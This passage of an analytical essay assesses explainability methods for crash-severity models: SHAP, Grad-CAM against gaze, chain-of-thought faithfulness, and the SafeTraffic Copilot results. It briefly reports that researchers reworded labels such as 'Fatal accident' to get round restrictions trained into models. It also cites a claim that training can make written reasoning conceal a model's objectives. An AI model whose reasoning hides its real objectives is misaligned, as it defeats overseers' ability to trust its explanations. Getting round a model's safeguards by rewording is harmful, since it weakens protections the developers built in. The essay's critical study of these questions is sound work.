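Rarity matters because the ranking averages the absolute size of an input's attributions over all records. In a logistic regression with independent inputs, an attribution is the coefficient multiplied by the difference between the input's value and its average. Police reported alcohol for 3.3% of the Ohio vehicles. With an invented coefficient of 1.5, alcohol would get an attribution of 1.45 for each of those vehicles and −0.05 for each of the rest, so the average size would be about 0.10. A factor with a coefficient of 0.3 that applied to half of all vehicles would average 0.15 and rank higher. The ranking shows which inputs spread out the predictions most across all crashes, so a police chief who read it as a list of dangers would underestimate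 the danger of alcohol.

Roy, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Driver Safety Scoring Through Inverse Crash Probability Modeling*, studied risk to pedestrians and cyclists with a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. They had 23,194 American crash records but needed examples of safe driving to compare them with. They made these by editing crash records, improving the weather in 90% of the samples and the lighting in 80%, and changing the time to daytime in 70%. Poor lighting then ranked first by SHAP, with an average attribution of 0.159, and bad weather ranked second, with 0.115.

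The forest had learned to distinguish real crash records from edited ones, and the researchers had edited lighting and weather, among other things. Even if the SHAP values describe the forest accurately, their ranking is therefore weak evidence that darkness is the main danger to pedestrians, though it may well be. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their way of making safe examples distorted the model, which gave the road surface only 1.9% of the total importance. They corrected the final safety score with penalties based on road-safety research, such as 40% for ice. The SHAP values explain a slightly different program from the one that produces the score, because they leave out these penalties and come from a second forest that the researchers trained separately.

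A single ranking of inputs for all crashes can also hide differences between injury classes. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) ranks the inputs separately for each injury class in crashes of automated vehicles. The movement of the other party contributed most to predictions of no injury and of minor injury. For moderate or worse injuries, the speed environment and the automated vehicle's operating conditions had more influence. Rankings for the rarest class deserve the most caution. Zhu and colleagues applied SHAP to their New York models, but these models missed nearly all fatal crashes, so the attributions can reveal little about what makes a crash fatal.

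### Heat maps and where drivers look

For video models, researchers usually show attributions as a heat map over the frame, with warm colours on the regions that contributed most to the accident score. Karim, Li and Qin (2021), in *Towards explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for early anticipation of traffic accidents*, used a method called Grad-CAM. Partway through their network, a frame has become a grid of 14 by 14 cells, with 512 numbers for each cell. Each of these 512 positions is a channel. Grad-CAM calculates how much the accident score would rise if a channel's numbers rose slightly, and averages this over the grid to give the channel a weight, α. The heat in a cell is then

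heat = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + α₅₁₂A₅₁₂)

where the A's are the cell's own numbers. Finally, the software enlarges the grid to the size of the frame. Each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a picture only 224 pixels wide, so a distant cyclist may be smaller than one cell. The map also covers only the current frame, although the network's memory carries information from earlier ones. If the score rose because a car had swerved half a second before, the map might not show it.

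Karim and colleagues judged the maps by comparing them with human gaze. They tracked the eyes of 12 people watching 100 clips, half of which contained a crash, and measured how far each map's values rose above its average at the places where people looked. Grad-CAM scored 1.23 standard deviations on crash clips and 0.50 on normal ones. Three related methods, applied to the same network, scored 1.23, 1.13 and 0.10 on crash clips.

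Karim and colleagues compared heat maps with human gaze and concluded that Grad-CAM and its near-identical variant explain the network best. But this assumes that the network relies on the things people look at, and a heat map is supposed to help test that assumption. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, a match with human gaze makes a map plausible. A researcher could test whether it is also faithful, meaning that it shows what the network uses, by masking the hot regions and checking whether the accident score falls. Karim and colleagues call gaze a reasonable but not ideal reference, because people look at one spot at a time and can miss things that a network uses. Heat maps would also be a poor way to detect a network that recognises crash clips by their video quality, because blur covers the whole frame and the hottest regions might still be cars.

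In *Mind the Gap*, Ryu and Wallraven (2026) made a more detailed comparison between drivers and vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text. They cut 100 dashcam videos into overlapping two-second clips. The last clip ended half a second before the collision, or half a second before the end of the video if there was no collision. Thirty licensed drivers judged whether an accident was coming, and their macro F1 rose from 0.46 on the earliest clips to 0.88 on the last. Five models, none newer than mid-2025, reached at most 0.62 on the last clips without extra guidance.

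Ryu and Wallraven computed heat maps for the three models whose internal numbers were accessible, multiplying each input value by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that input. They summed these values within seven kinds of region, including vehicles, people and road surface, ranked the regions by their totals, and compared this ranking with the drivers'. The best-scoring of the three models agreed with the drivers less than the drivers agreed with one another, and this gap stayed constant as the accident approached. Instructions to pay special attention to vehicles, and others like them, slightly improved the models' predictions but apparently not their agreement with the drivers.

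Ryu and Wallraven's results give little evidence that human-like heat maps are a sign of sound predictions. For accident videos, they found no relationship between the heat maps' agreement with humans and the models' accuracy under any form of guidance. They found one only for normal driving with written guidance, where agreement averaged 0.48 on the videos that the models classified more accurately and 0.36 on the others, on a scale from −1 to 1.

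*Seeing What Matters* (Ryu, Ju and Wallraven, 2025) describes an earlier virtual-reality experiment in which 71 drivers approached a fork in the road, where trees suddenly blocked the safe path and the other path led off a cliff. Thirty observers and several models predicted from short clips which way each driver would go. As the moment of choice came closer, the models' predictions improved, but their attribution maps agreed less with human attention. The researchers conclude that the models rely on different visual strategies from people. That is likely, but the maps could also misrepresent what the models used, and gaze data cannot show which explanation is correct.

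Gaze may not even explain human judgements of danger. In *Visual Sampling Behavior Does not Explain Risk Perception*, Lorenz, Hilbert and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 27 people as they watched dashcam videos and continuously rated the risk, and found that the participants' gaze did not explain their ratings.

### Baselines, correlated inputs and rival methods

An attribution depends on the baseline the analyst chooses. In the invented example, the baseline was a crash with neither alcohol nor a work zone. If the baseline is instead a sober driver's crash in a work zone, alcohol gets 0.52 and the work zone gets zero. If it is a drunk driver's crash outside a work zone, the work zone gets 0.35 and alcohol gets zero. Each attribution is correct for its baseline, but the traffic police and the roadworks contractor might prefer different ones, so a published attribution should state its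 baseline.

Correlated inputs make both models and their attributions hard to interpret. In the Ohio ranking, a low age for the youngest person in the vehicle lowered the predicted severity, but a low age for the driver raised it. Castellani and colleagues suggest that young drivers may take more risks, but correlation between the age columns could also produce these opposite effects. The vehicles carried 1.35 people on average, so at least 65% held only the driver, whose age was then also the minimum and the mean. For these vehicles, the three columns contain the same number, and the regression can give one a positive coefficient and another a negative one as long as the total fits. Changing a lone driver's age changes all three columns, so only the sum of their attributions means much.

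Correlation can also make an input seem unimportant. Rush hour had an average attribution of only 0.004 in Roy and colleagues' full model, because the columns for the hour and for night contained much of the same information. When they reduced the analysis to a few broad factors without those columns, rush hour ranked first. Some analysts remove overlapping inputs before they train a model. Reyya and Cheng did this with crash data from North Carolina, combining closely correlated columns or dropping the one that mattered less for interpretation, which they call a subjective decision for each agency. Removing overlap makes the attributions steadier, but an input that stays in the model may get credit that belongs to one the analyst removed.

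*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) cites research from 2022 in which SHAP, gradient methods and LIME produced substantially different attributions for the same model. LIME fits a simple linear equation to the model's outputs on many slightly altered copies of a record. Practitioners had no reliable way to decide which method to believe. *FLEX* (2025) found more agreement on crash data. It ranks inputs by how often they have to change to alter the predicted severity, and its ranking largely matched SHAP's, with the type of road surface last, but the scores varied a lot from sample to sample.

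The disagreement can also come from the models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* finds that tree-based and linear models have different SHAP values even when they make the same prediction and the explanation method is fixed. Balfaqih and Arief's freight models differed by less than four percentage points in accuracy, but the lists of their five most important inputs had an average overlap of only 0.44, where 1 means identical lists. Two lists that share three of their five inputs have about this much overlap. Retraining one small neural network on a new random sample produced lists with an average overlap of only 0.38 with its earlier ones, compared with 0.76 and 0.80 for the two kinds of tree model.

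### From the model's inputs to the cause of an injury

Even a correct attribution describes the model, not the cause of an injury, and the data may rule out causal conclusions. Reyya and Cheng's 202,822 records are all of crashes, and their models estimate whether alcohol, distraction or speeding contributed to a crash that has already happened. If wet roads cause many extra crashes among sober drivers, a smaller share of wet-road crashes will involve alcohol, and "wet road" will get a negative attribution for drink-driving even if just as many people drive drunk in the rain.

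Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) write in *Semantic4Safety* that attributions alone offer limited practical guidance, so they estimated causal effects separately. They measured features such as road area and emergency space in street photographs of about 30,000 incident sites in Austin, Texas, and trained a tree-based model to predict which of five types of incident occurred. After computing SHAP values, they reweighted the records so that sites with a lot of emergency space and sites with little were similar in the other measured features. They concluded that more emergency space and drivable area reduce risk, while too much visual openness can increase it. This is a better basis for rebuilding a road than a SHAP ranking, but reweighting cannot adjust for anything the researchers did not measure, such as how fast people drove. All the photographs also come from places where an incident happened,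 so they provide little evidence about why other places had none.

Policy advice sometimes relies on attributions without evidence that changing an input would prevent crashes. When Roy and colleagues removed the lighting inputs, their model's ability to separate crashes from safe examples fell by 7.6%, and on that basis they list better lighting among the most effective investments. The 7.6% measures how much worse the model performs without lighting information, not how many crashes street lamps would prevent, and the editing of the safe examples probably inflated it. Street lamps may be an excellent investment, but showing this requires other evidence, such as crash counts before and after their installation.

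### Why attributions are still useful

The best argument for attributions is that software computes them from the model's behaviour. To calculate Shapley values, a program runs the model repeatedly with different inputs and records how the output changes. The values may depend on the choice of baseline or divide an interaction's effect among several inputs, but they cannot be just a plausible story, and other researchers can repeat the calculation.

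Researchers can also check whether the inputs with the largest attributions influence the predictions. Balfaqih and Arief replaced the five highest-ranked inputs of each freight model with their average values. This changed the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points on average and reversed 22.5% of the predictions, compared with 4.7 points and 5.2% when they replaced five random inputs. Most of the inputs were yes-or-no columns, where an average such as 0.3 never occurs in a real record, so they repeated the test with values drawn from real records. The changes were then 19.3 points for the highest-ranked inputs and 5.9 for random ones. LIME's rankings did nearly as well as SHAP's. Balfaqih and Arief infer that the models' lists differ because the models differ, not because of errors in the method.

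There is less evidence of this kind for accident models, but it supports the same conclusion. Roy and colleagues retrained their forest several times, leaving out a different group of inputs each time, and the drops in performance correlated at 0.94 with the SHAP values. This test is less direct than changing the inputs of an already trained model, because a retrained model can make up for a missing input with correlated ones.

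*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tests attributions by turning them back into predictions. Of the four methods compared, SHAP reproduced the original model's outputs best and LIME worst. A method that passes such tests can still be wrong in detail, since according to *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), neither SHAP nor LIME always gives the right direction of change when an input changes.

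SHAP also has trouble detecting the effects of missing things. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested whether SHAP could identify which features inside a language model were affected when emotional content was inserted into or deleted from text. SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 and 0.509 for deletions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers think a deletion changes many features by amounts too small to detect. If deep accident models behave the same way, SHAP may be better at finding the effect of a hazard in the scene than that of a missing stop sign.

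## The claim that language models reason at a higher semantic level

Attribution produces numbers, whereas a language model can write sentences about speed, darkness and seat belts. Many traffic researchers conclude that language models work differently from other deep networks. *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) says that such models transform the forecasting of road users' movements "from a low-level pattern recognition task to one grounded in semantic understanding". *LIFT* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025), a paper on truck drivers' risk, contrasts "traditional black-box prediction methods" with the "semantic reasoning" of language models. *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls language models "inherently more interpretable" because they can write explanations. A review, *Large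 Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (Karim, Shi and colleagues, 2025), says that chains of thought provide "transparency into the model's reasoning process".

Such claims are also common outside traffic research. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify what 1,000 papers on chains of thought from 2024 and 2025 claimed about interpretability. In 217 of them, the method or the safety argument depended on the written reasoning accurately describing the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 37 papers on autonomous systems, a group the researchers also checked by hand.

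Statements like these combine three claims that need different evidence. The first is that text keeps meaning that coded fields lose. The second is that a language model adds background knowledge about roads and people that is not in the crash data. The third is that the model arrives at its prediction through the concepts its explanation names, and only this claim, if true, would make the explanation faithful.

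### The input claim: text instead of codes

*Learning Traffic Crashes as Language* (2024) argues that turning crash descriptions into categories often loses the connections among drivers, vehicles and surroundings. Suppose an officer writes that a van braked for a dog, a car swerved round the van and a lorry hit the car. The coded record might contain "animal on road", "swerving" and "three vehicles", but not who did what or in what order.

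Text also suits the way agencies store crash data. Washington State, whose records *CrashSage* uses, has separate tables for crashes, road segments, vehicles and people. Since a crash can involve any number of vehicles and people, its records don't fit neatly into one row with fixed columns. A written description can vary in length and link each person to the right vehicle.

But the text in many of these studies comes from the coded fields, not from an officer. *CrashSage* generates its descriptions from the four tables. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Narratives to Probabilistic Reasoning*, made 582,307 "narratives" of Michigan crashes by joining the records of the two drivers involved. Text produced this way cannot contain more information about the crash than the record did. In the notation of information theory,

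I(outcome; text) ≤ I(outcome; record)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The inequality still holds if a language model polishes the wording, as in *CrashSage*, because any detail it adds about the crash is a guess. Generated text can avoid the losses that come from squeezing several tables into one row, but it cannot bring back the dog.

Converting data into text can also discard information. *Towards Explainable Traffic Flow Prediction with Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the list of places around each traffic sensor with a summary of the area's character. For example, it describes a sensor near housing and an airport as being in a mixed residential and transport zone.

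To test the input claim, researchers could train the same model on the same crashes three times, using the coded fields, sentences generated from those fields, and the officers' own narratives. Better predictions from the narratives would support the claim, especially if shuffling their sentences removed the advantage. Equally good predictions from all three versions would count against it. The researchers would first have to delete phrases such as "pronounced dead at the scene", which reveal the severity the model is supposed to predict. The official codes are also an imperfect standard. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026) cautions that a model is not necessarily wrong when its reading of a narrative differs from the official code.

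### The knowledge claim: information from outside the crash data

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text before anyone trains them on crash data. Dai and colleagues say this gives the models common sense, traffic rules and social conventions to apply to a prediction. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may infer from a series of risky manoeuvres that a driver is tired, even though the data has no field for fatigue.

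Background knowledge should help most with rare outcomes, because a model trained on thousands of accounts of motorcycle crashes may need few examples to classify a collision between a motorcycle and a lorry as dangerous. Researchers could test whether a model relies on this knowledge by replacing "motorcycle" and "no helmet" with arbitrary codes. A model that does should perform worse, particularly with few training examples, while a model that learned everything from the crash data should do about as well once it was trained on the codes.

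Knowledge that seems to come from a language model may come from its prompt. Yang and colleagues predicted whether drivers at 18 Minnesota intersections would yield to pedestrians. They fitted a logistic regression to the training data and put its findings in the prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with four reasoning steps and two worked examples. GPT-4o was right in 91.1% of the test cases, compared with 88.1% for the regression, and explained its predictions by citing factors such as vehicle speed and road markings. The researchers take these explanations as evidence of expert-like reasoning, but the model may have been repeating information from the prompt.

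One of the worked examples contradicts the regression by listing parking lots among the features that make yielding more likely. Drivers did yield more often at sites with parking lots (51%, compared with 16% elsewhere), but in the regression, which controls for the other factors, a parking lot multiplies the odds of yielding by 0.197. Yang and colleagues had decided to trust the regression wherever it disagreed with the raw percentages, so a model that copied the example would give a reason that conflicts with their own analysis.

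Background knowledge can also be wrong for a particular case. Hu and colleagues warn that general-purpose models may produce "hallucinated interpretations" of traffic data, so they give their own model findings from research papers. Even correct knowledge makes explanations harder to judge, because a model that has learned why darkness, speed and alcohol are dangerous can write a convincing explanation based on any of them, whether or not that factor affected the prediction.

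### Why the computation claim does not follow

A language model is itself a deep network. The Michigan model, a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion weights, first turns each token into a list of 2,048 numbers. Sixteen successive layers then combine the numbers of different tokens. None of these numbers is labeled "dark", much as the column for darkness loses its label in the first hidden layer of a severity network. Words appear again only in the output.

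Hu and colleagues argue that feeding traffic data into a language model through an extra encoder (a network that converts the data directly into the model's internal numbers) makes the whole system as inexplicable as older methods, because the encoder is a black box. The same objection applies to the language model's own layers.

The input and knowledge claims can both be true even if the computation claim is false. Suppose two models are given the same narrative of a crash at 2 a.m. involving a driver who had been drinking. Both have learned that alcohol and darkness are dangerous, both predict a severe injury, and both give alcohol as the reason for the prediction. The first model's prediction would change if the driver had been sober, but the second's would change only if the crash had happened by day. Only the first model's explanation is faithful, even though the text preserved the relevant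 facts and both models had the relevant knowledge.

A language model's prediction can depend on things unrelated to the crash. Karim and colleagues' review describes a study of crash severity in which researchers reworded labels such as "Fatal accident" to get round restrictions that developers had trained into the models. If a model avoids an answer because it contains the word "fatal", an explanation about weather and speed omits the real reason. The review treats the chains of thought in that study as insight into the models' reasoning because they mention the surroundings, the drivers and the vehicles. But the models could have written about those factors without basing their predictions on them.

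Barez and colleagues discuss a serious argument for the computation claim. On a hard problem, a model may have to write down intermediate results before it can reach the answer, which makes the text part of the computation. A five-vehicle pile-up might require this if the model has to work out who hit whom before it can identify the driver at fault. Ordinary severity prediction probably doesn't. The Tennessee model outputs an injury class as a single token with no written reasoning, so a model that writes a chain of thought for the same task may not need it.

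Some evidence also suggests that language models represent meaning and not just spelling. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* cites a search system that found relevant crash narratives even when they didn't contain the words in the query. This makes it more plausible that a network has internal numbers corresponding to concepts such as "driving the wrong way", but it doesn't show that a particular prediction depends on them.

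Barez and colleagues expect a model's chain of thought to differ from its computation because a transformer processes many things in parallel, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of words. Several routes through the network may contribute to an answer, and the text typically describes only one. They acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from small models and may not fully apply to larger ones.

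Traffic researchers disagree about this. In the Michigan study, Chen and colleagues write that the internal reasoning of language models "remains opaque" and that their rationales may sound plausible without reflecting the computation. *CrashSage* describes exposing the internal reasoning process as an advantage of language models, but also notes that their distributed representations are difficult to interpret. It explains its own trained model by computing scores for individual words.

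### Faithfulness as a correct causal abstraction

Barez and colleagues make the computation claim precise by defining an explanation as faithful if it describes a correct causal abstraction of the computation that produced the output. A causal abstraction is a simplified model of a system. Each of its variables stands for a part of the system, and changing a variable has the same effect in the simplified model as changing the matching part has in the system.

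Suppose a language model explains an invented crash as follows: "The car was travelling at 80 mph, so the impact was violent. It was dark. The driver wore no seat belt and had no protection. A violent impact without protection is usually fatal." Leaving the darkness aside for now, this amounts to a small causal model with two variables, V for a violent impact and U for an unprotected driver:

prediction = fatal if V and U are both true, otherwise not fatal

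To check the explanation, a researcher would look for internal numbers that represent V and U. The next step is to run the network on this record, r, but replace the numbers for U with those from a run on another record, s, in which the driver wore a belt. If the abstraction is correct, the network's answer should change to "not fatal". More generally, for any two records,

network's answer for r with U taken from s = explanation's answer for V(r) and U(s)

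and the same must hold when the researcher replaces V. Researchers call such a replacement an interchange intervention.

An interchange intervention is a stricter test than comparing predictions. In the invented night-and-alcohol data, the explanation "severe because of alcohol" matched 98% of the night model's predictions. An interchange intervention would expose the error because no numbers in that model both represent alcohol and affect its answer.

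### Four conditions applied to one crash

Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four conditions. Suppose the record of the invented crash also notes that a helicopter took the driver to hospital, and the explanation doesn't mention it. Saroj and colleagues want analysts to look for entries like this, which could reveal the outcome.

| Condition | What it requires | How the crash explanation could fail |
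|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step affects the answer | Changing "it was dark" to "it was daylight" in the reasoning makes no difference |
| Causal dependence | The answer depends on the stated reasoning | The model predicts "fatal" because of the helicopter, whatever the reasoning contains |
| Completeness | The explanation includes every critical cause | Speed and the missing belt matter, but so does the helicopter |
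| Soundness | The reasoning meets the relevant standards, such as logic | The model infers a violent impact from the speed, although the car only scraped a barrier |

A check for causal relevance that changes one step at a time can make relevant steps look irrelevant. If the model predicts a death whenever the speed is high or the belt is missing, and both are true of a crash, changing either step alone leaves the prediction the same, but changing both would change it.

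Causal relevance concerns the individual steps of the reasoning, while causal dependence concerns whether the conclusion comes from that reasoning. Barez and colleagues compare reasoning that lacks causal dependence to the arguments of a person with an ulterior motive, which may all be correct but are not why the person made the decision.

Completeness is a matter of degree. Suppose the model gives a 5% probability of death without any of these facts, 30% after adding the speed and the missing belt, and 90% after adding the helicopter. An explanation that cites only the speed and the belt accounts for 25 of the 85 percentage points. Both facts do affect the prediction, but a reader would wrongly conclude that they are the main reasons for it.

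Barez and colleagues are not entirely consistent about soundness. They write that it is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason incorrectly, but then describe all four conditions as jointly necessary. Treating soundness as a separate virtue makes more sense. If a model infers a violent impact from speed alone, a faithful explanation must include that mistake, and a developer would want to see it.

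Whether a flawed explanation is still useful depends on how it is flawed. Barez and colleagues consider an explanation actively misleading if it describes a decision process that the model did not use. If it only omits a shortcut that the model also used, they consider it incomplete but potentially useful once researchers have validated it.

### How much an explanation may leave out

No written explanation could list billions of arithmetic operations, so a standard that required this would be useless. In *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) responds to the objection that explanations of opaque models are mere rationalisations. Scientists learn a great deal from idealised models, which deliberately misrepresent some features of what they describe, such as by ignoring friction. Fleisher argues that explanation methods such as LIME work similarly and can provide real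 understanding without matching the opaque model perfectly. This responds to Rudin's objection that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere.

Barez and colleagues accept much of this. They require a chain of thought to work as an idealised causal model, not to put every internal computation into words. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, go further and argue that tests shouldn't count a chain of thought as unfaithful whenever it omits an influence, because it may only be incomplete.

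LIME fits a simple equation to a model's outputs, so the simplification is at least partly tied to the model's behaviour. A chain of thought has no comparable tie to the language model's computation, so researchers have to establish the connection by experiment before they can call the text an idealisation.

*SIDEs* (2024) proposes a way to distinguish successful idealisations from deceptive explanations. The criteria are how closely an explanation matches the model, whether its simplifications suit the context in which people use it, and whether users understand its limits. The paper finds that feature-importance and counterfactual methods commonly fail as idealisations.

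In the crash example, if a wet road raised the probability of death from 90% to 91%, the explanation could omit it and most readers would lose nothing. But omitting the helicopter would mislead an agency that wanted to estimate the benefits of lower speeds. Whether an omission is acceptable therefore depends partly on the decision the reader has to make. An analyst who only wants to sort old records by severity could ignore the helicopter, as long as future records also contain that entry.

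Barez and colleagues reject the objection that faithfulness is too much to ask because humans also rationalise their decisions. They argue that investigators can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, while people often rely on a chain of thought without checking it. They add that training can lead to written reasoning that conceals a model's objectives, and that researchers can inspect a model's internal numbers in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's thoughts.

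An unfaithful explanation can still be useful as an argument about the crash. Barez and colleagues describe a medical model that finds the right diagnosis by copying similar cases but justifies it with textbook knowledge, which a doctor can verify. A safety analyst could likewise check the recorded speed and seat-belt use and decide whether they make a fatal injury likely. But the analyst would be assessing the argument rather than the model, and could agree with every step without discovering that the prediction depended on the helicopter.

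## What prediction studies on crash records show

A language model that reasons about the meaning of a crash description should predict the outcome better than a model that uses only codes. Some researchers therefore treat higher scores as evidence of reasoning. In 2024, *Learning Traffic Crashes as Language* introduced CrashLLM, a group of language models that predict the type of crash, the number of people injured, and the severity of their injuries. The CrashLLM models spread their predictions over many classes, while conventional models mostly predicted the most common one. The paper describes this as "validating that the improved accuracies arise from enhanced reasoning capabilities".

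CrashLLM was the forerunner of SafeTraffic Copilot, which a team at Johns Hopkins University published in *Nature Communications* in October 2025. The preprint, *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Traffic Crash Pattern Prediction and Safety Interventions*, calls the system TrafficSafe. CrashLLM is adapted from Llama 2 (2023) and SafeTraffic Copilot from Llama 3.1 (2024), both open models from Meta.

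### Turning a crash record into text

Textualisation converts the coded fields of a crash record into sentences. For SafeTraffic Copilot, the developers started with federal tables of crashes, roads, vehicles and people in Washington State and Illinois in 2022. They matched each crash to the vehicles and people involved by crash number, and to the stretch of road by route and milepost. Where the tables had gaps, they used GPT-4 to describe details such as the number of lanes from a satellite picture of the place. They then merged similar categories, such as "pedalcyclist struck by vehicle" and "pedalcyclist strikes vehicle". Finally, GPT-4o rewrote the fields as four paragraphs of about 100 words each, covering the time and place, the road, the vehicles' movements, and the vehicles and people themselves. According to the preprint, this produced 58,903 descriptions containing 12.74 million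 words.

One crash record describes a collision involving three vehicles in Bremerton, Washington. It happened at 2 p.m. on a dry road with a 30 mph speed limit. The first vehicle was moving straight ahead, the second was stopped in traffic, and no airbags deployed. The correct predictions are a rear-end collision, no apparent injury and zero people injured.

Converting the tables to text can lose information. One Illinois description lists two vehicles, two drivers and two passengers in the third row, but a reader can't tell which vehicle the passengers were in. Zhao, Wang and colleagues give another Illinois example in *Customizing Large Language Models for Reliable and Interpretable Traffic Crash Prediction*, the supplement to the preprint. It describes one vehicle, a driver who failed to yield, and a 42-year-old woman listed as a passenger in an unknown position. The correct crash type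 is a collision with a pedestrian, but the text mentions no pedestrian, so the "passenger" may be the person the car hit. Some of the answers treated as correct are also doubtful. For one Washington crash, they are one person injured and a severity of "no apparent injury".

### Answers as new tokens

An ordinary language model could express the same answer in many ways, such as "probably fatal" or "the driver died", which would be hard to score. SafeTraffic Copilot therefore adds a new token for each possible answer. There are four for the number of people injured, five for severity, and 14 or 16 for the type of crash, depending on the state. It then fine-tunes an existing model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. After each description, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable.

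Adjusting all the weights would take a lot of memory, so the developers used low-rank adaptation. This method leaves an existing table of weights, W, unchanged and adds a correction to it:

W′ = W + s × B × A

Here B is a tall, narrow table, A is a short, wide one, and s is a fixed scaling factor. In the Tennessee version of the system, B has eight columns. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

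To make a prediction, the model condenses the description into a final list of internal numbers, h. It multiplies these by a list of weights for each token, u, and adds up the products. The probability of token k is

p(k) = e^(h·uₖ) ÷ Σ e^(h·uⱼ)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. An ordinary severity network calculates its class probabilities with the same formula, except that its sum covers only the five classes. The preprint describes the task as text-based reasoning, but the model writes no reasoning before its answer. Nor is the token for a fatal crash the English word "fatal". It is new to the model, which has to learn from the crash records when to output it.

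The developers use the probability of the chosen token as a confidence score, and predictions with higher scores were more accurate. For the number of people injured in Washington crashes, accuracy was above 65% when the score exceeded 0.4 and above 80% when it exceeded 0.6. Among Illinois crashes that the model labelled fatal with a score above 0.6, 97.61% were fatal. This figure measures precision, not how many fatal crashes the model missed. The developers had also balanced the Illinois test data, which left fewer harmless crashes for the model to mislabel as fatal.

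Most of the model's ability to identify crash types comes from fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues tested the smaller Llama 3.1, with eight billion weights, on 1,000 descriptions from each state without fine-tuning it. It identified the crash type correctly in 30.3% of Washington cases and 15.7% of Illinois cases, while the fine-tuned version reached 75.6% and 70.1%. Putting five worked examples in the untuned model's prompt raised its accuracy to 22.9% in Illinois but lowered it to 26.4% in Washington. Background knowledge of traffic was not enough for this model, though some of its errors may have come from confusing categories. Washington's list has separate entries for "front end collision" and "head on collision", and the untuned model favoured a few categories, including "front end collision".

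### Explanations computed from outside

SafeTraffic Copilot explains its predictions by attribution, which estimates how much each part of the crash description contributed, rather than by writing an explanation. A program splits the description at commas and full stops, and GPT-4o sorts the pieces into groups by subject, such as driver behaviour or road surface. There are 14 groups for Washington and 12 for Illinois. The program then deletes different combinations of groups, runs the model on what remains, and uses the Shapley formula to divide the change in the answer's probability among the groups. With 14 groups there are 16,384 combinations for each crash, so the program runs only a sample of them.

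In the preprint's example of a serious crash in Washington, the driver's behaviour added 0.258 to the confidence score, and information about the people, such as seat-belt use, added 0.149. Daylight and a dry road lowered the score by 0.009. For a fatal crash in Illinois, the work zone added 0.462 and the driver's blood alcohol 0.284.

Under the preprint's formula, the contributions add up to the difference between the confidence score for the full description and the score for the instructions alone. The preprint describes this sum as the confidence score itself, which is correct only if the model gives the answer a probability of zero when it sees no description. Deleting sentences is also a problem because the model learned from complete descriptions, and its output for one with half the sentences missing may partly reflect how unusual the text is.

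Like SHAP values, these attributions describe the model, not the causes of crashes, but the developers base policy advice on them. They suggest compulsory alcohol tests in work zones because, on average, the work zone contributed 0.03 to predictions of severe crashes when the driver was sober and 0.22 when the driver had been drinking. The data contain only crashes, so the confidence score cannot be used to estimate how much drinking raises the chance of crashing in a work zone.

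### The reported 41.7% gain

The preprint reports that SafeTraffic Copilot's F1 scores were 41.7% higher on average than those of conventional models. In the Washington injury task, four of the seven conventional models have exactly the same accuracy, precision and F1: logistic regression, a decision tree, and two methods that combine many small trees, AdaBoost and CatBoost.

Their scores are what a model would get by always predicting the largest class. Suppose this class makes up a share p of the test crashes. The model's accuracy is then p. For the largest class, its precision is also p and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 2p ÷ (1 + p). Every other class scores zero. To get the weighted averages, multiply the precision and F1 of the largest class by p:

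| | Formula | With p = 0.495 | Reported for all four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | p | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Weighted precision | p² | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| Weighted F1 | 2p² ÷ (1 + p) | 0.328 | 0.328 |

*Learning Traffic Crashes as Language* compares CrashLLM with six conventional models. Five of the six score the same as a model that always predicts the largest injury class (p = 0.353), and four score the same as one that always predicts the largest severity class (p = 0.339). The paper reports that CrashLLM raised the average F1 from 34.9% to 53.8%, but much of this gain is over models that had learned almost nothing about injuries or severity.

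The settings may explain why the models learned so little. CatBoost improves its predictions in small steps, and the learning rate controls their size. Zhao and colleagues tried only rates from 0.0001 to 0.001, with at most 180 steps, whereas rates near 0.1 are common. Even 180 steps at a rate of 0.001 add up to less than a fifth of one step at a rate of 1, so CatBoost may hardly have moved from its starting guess.

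In the Washington data, crashes without apparent injury outnumbered fatal ones by nearly 100 to 1. The developers also corrected for this imbalance by sampling the classes evenly when they fine-tuned the language model. Among the conventional models, only the random forest's listed settings include weights that correct for such an imbalance, and it had the highest F1 of those models for both injuries and severity in Washington. This weakens CrashLLM's argument that a wider spread of predictions is a sign of reasoning, since a wider spread can also come from how researchers balance the training data.

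The largest gain in the preprint, more than 130%, is for the type of crash in Washington. It probably comes from comparing two different kinds of F1. The random forest has an accuracy of 0.740 on this task but an F1 of only 0.274. The methods section describes the scores as weighted, but a weighted F1 can't be that low with such a high accuracy. For an accuracy of a, the lowest possible weighted F1 is

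2a² ÷ (1 + a)

which is 0.629 when a is 0.740. The 0.274 may be a macro F1, which poor results on rare crash types would pull down. CrashLLM's paper supports this suspicion. There, CatBoost has an accuracy of 0.702 and an F1 of 0.667 on the same 14 crash types. In the preprint, its accuracy is slightly higher, at 0.715, but its F1 is 0.329.

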